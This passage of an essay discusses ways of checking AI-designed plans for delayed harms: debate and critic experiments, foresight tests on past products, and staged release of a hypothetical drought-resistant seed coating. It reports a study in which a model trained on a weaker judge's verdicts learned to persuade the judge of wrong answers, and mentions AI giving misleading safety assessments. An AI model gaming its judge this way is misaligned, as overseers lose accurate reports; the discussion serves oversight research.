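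Results with weaker AI systems as judges were mixed. After reading the debates, one model improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while a much smaller one fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. In this study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so long arguments may be unnecessary.

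Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and peak accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3 percent. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it won almost every time by writing more.

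The researchers in all three experiments could measure accuracy because they already knew the right answers. This means they tested debate on questions quite unlike whether a pension reform will fail in 2055. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments of such work without intending to deceive. Irving, who proposed debate, is one of the four authors.

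### The lord and the gunpowder

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, gives a more hopeful view of critics. It describes an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. If the candidates criticise one another, the child may only need to check some basic facts to know whom to choose.

Wentworth's example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* suggests that even this could be too hard. A medieval lord is at war with someone who knows slightly more about technology. The enemy's expert runs water through a heap of dung, then mixes what comes out with coal and brimstone, which looks to the lord like a strange ceremony. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see his defences from afar. However long they debate, the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who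 is right. He could make the powder himself, but he would be handling explosives and following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

Gunpowder is a fairly easy case, though, because it acts at once. The lord could have a servant throw a pinch of the powder into a fire from a safe distance. The honest adviser could also break the claim into parts that are easy to test, such as whether the salt from the dung heap makes charcoal burn faster. The lord would have a much harder time if the advisers disagreed about a delayed harm. Suppose one says that the town's new lead pipes will slowly dull the children's minds, and the other denies it. No experiment could settle the question before the lord had to decide about the pipes.

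Critics could still help with some delayed harms. Molina and Rowland's argument about CFCs consisted of claims that chemists could check separately, such as whether ultraviolet light frees chlorine from the gas. A critic who had thought of the ozone layer in 1930 might have persuaded a sceptical judge. But Molina and Rowland's argument left out the reactions on polar clouds, and a judge who confirms every step in an argument can still miss a step that nobody mentioned.

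### Testing foresight on past harms

People could use past cases to test whether an AI system is good at thinking of delayed harms. They would give the system only what was known in 1955, describe thalidomide, and ask what might go wrong. If it recommended a study in pregnant animals, and did similarly well on many other products, they would have some reason to take its warnings about new plans seriously.

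The main difficulty is leakage, where knowledge of the answer gets into the test. Current language models were trained on text about thalidomide, and telling them to ignore everything after 1955 does not remove what they learned. Training a model only on old documents is better, but a later preface or a wrongly dated article can still reveal the answer. Such a model also has far less text to learn from, so it may be much weaker than the one people want to judge. The question can leak information too, since asking specifically about pregnancy reveals most of the answer, and a list of only notorious products gives the model reason to predict a disaster every time.

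The list therefore has to include products that proved harmless. Suppose 10 products out of 100 caused a late harm, and the model warns about 8 of those 10 and 45 of the other 90. It catches 80 percent of the harms, but only 8 of its 53 warnings, or 15 percent, are correct. Warnings also have to be specific. A warning such as "This may have unknown long-term effects" applies to every new product, so it should not count as catching a harm.

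Researchers could avoid leakage altogether by asking about the future. They could record a model's predictions for every drug that the FDA approves this year and compare them with later safety warnings. But the FDA approved only about 30 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2019. At the rate Doernberg and colleagues found, it would take action on only about seven of a year's approvals within 12 years.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience tried to predict the results of 50 real A/B tests run by companies. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance, and their confident answers were hardly more accurate. A majority vote didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. An AI judge that could decline to answer half the questions did somewhat better on the rest. It scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1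 is perfect agreement, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.56. The advantage could therefore be tiny, and predicting the result of a short trial is quite different from foreseeing a harm 20 years away.

A good record on past products would also be of limited use when harms depend on undiscovered science. In 1928, when Midgley began looking for a safer refrigerant, Chapman had not yet published his explanation of how ozone forms. A model with only that year's knowledge would have had to work out the chemistry of the ozone layer itself.

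### Staged release of a crop treatment

Staged release means widening the use of a plan step by step, with a check before each step. Unlike the other checks, it can reveal harms that nobody predicted, because people first try the plan in the real world on a small scale.

Suppose an AI system designs a seed coating that helps wheat survive drought. Experts can see that it works but can't fully understand why. The developers agree on four stages.

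| Stage | Harms it could reveal | Harms it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouses and laboratory animals, 1 year | Poisoning, deformed or infertile young | Damage to wild insects and soil |
| 20 field plots, 2 years | Deaths of bees, pollution of nearby streams | Rare allergies, slow build-up in soil |
| 200 farms, 5 years | More common allergies, falling harvests | Damage that takes longer than 7 years, or that needs a whole region of treated fields |
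| Whole country except a few untreated districts | Small effects on health, loss of wild species | Harm that appears a generation later |

Each entry in the middle column assumes that someone measures the right thing. If 30,000 people eat wheat from the 200 farms and one person in 10,000 is allergic to the coating, the chance of at least one case is 95 percent. But the developers will learn of a case only if a doctor reports the reaction and someone can trace the bread.

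Now suppose that each sowing leaves one unit of residue in the soil, that a tenth of the residue disappears every year, and that earthworms begin to die at six units. Just after the nth sowing, the soil contains

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

units of residue. This comes to 1.9 units after the second sowing, 5.2 after the seventh and 6.1 after the ninth. Even if the developers keep treating the original plots throughout the seven years of field trials, the worms there will still look healthy when the coating goes on sale nationally.

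The developers could have found the problem much sooner by measuring the residue, which nearly doubles between the first sowing and the second. They could also have put eight years' worth of coating on one plot in the first season. Neither test requires them to understand why the coating works, but somebody has to think of checking the soil. Process evaluation and AI critics can help by suggesting what to measure.

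Before each stage, the developers should write down what they will measure and which results would make them stop. They might agree to stop if treated farms have 20 percent fewer earthworms than similar untreated ones. Without such a rule, it is tempting to explain away bad results and continue, much as OceanGate kept diving after its sensors recorded a lasting change in the *Titan*'s hull. The rule also has to allow for chance. If the developers check a harmless coating ten times, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have about a 40 percent chance of stopping because of a false alarm. Requiring stronger evidence at each check would lower that chance, but they would then be slower to notice a real harm.

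Endpoints chosen in advance can't cover a harm nobody has imagined. The developers can partly make up for this by storing soil, grain and blood samples for later researchers to test for unforeseen harms. Children's teeth and old locks of hair served this purpose for lead, though mostly by luck. The developers also need to keep some districts untreated, or they may run out of unexposed comparison groups, as Kehoe's team did with leaded gasoline. Somebody independent should guarantee funding for monitoring before sales begin, since the manufacturer ended up controlling the follow-up that the 1926 committee requested.

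Limiting the scale of each stage reduces the number of people and fields exposed before a delayed harm appears. But a substance can remain in the environment after its use ends. Once farmers stop using the coating, the residue takes six to seven years to fall by half, and CFCs have lasted far longer. If the AI system also proposed a soil bacterium that did the same job and spread by itself, the developers would have good reason to choose the coating even if the bacterium worked somewhat better.

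According to Farquhar and colleagues, people who rely on correcting an AI system's bad behaviour after it appears must be able to notice that something is wrong, find a remedy that works, and replace the system, all before the damage becomes serious. The same applies to a plan. If the seed coating caused an allergy, its developers could probably meet these conditions, because they could withdraw the coating and people would stop eating it.

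They might not manage it if the coating slowly killed a useful wild insect. While only 200 farms used the coating, insects from neighbouring fields would keep replacing the dead ones, so counts on the treated farms might look normal. The decline would begin only when most neighbouring fields were treated too. Insects in the untreated districts could then help restore the population, if the developers had made those districts large enough before they knew which insect needed them.
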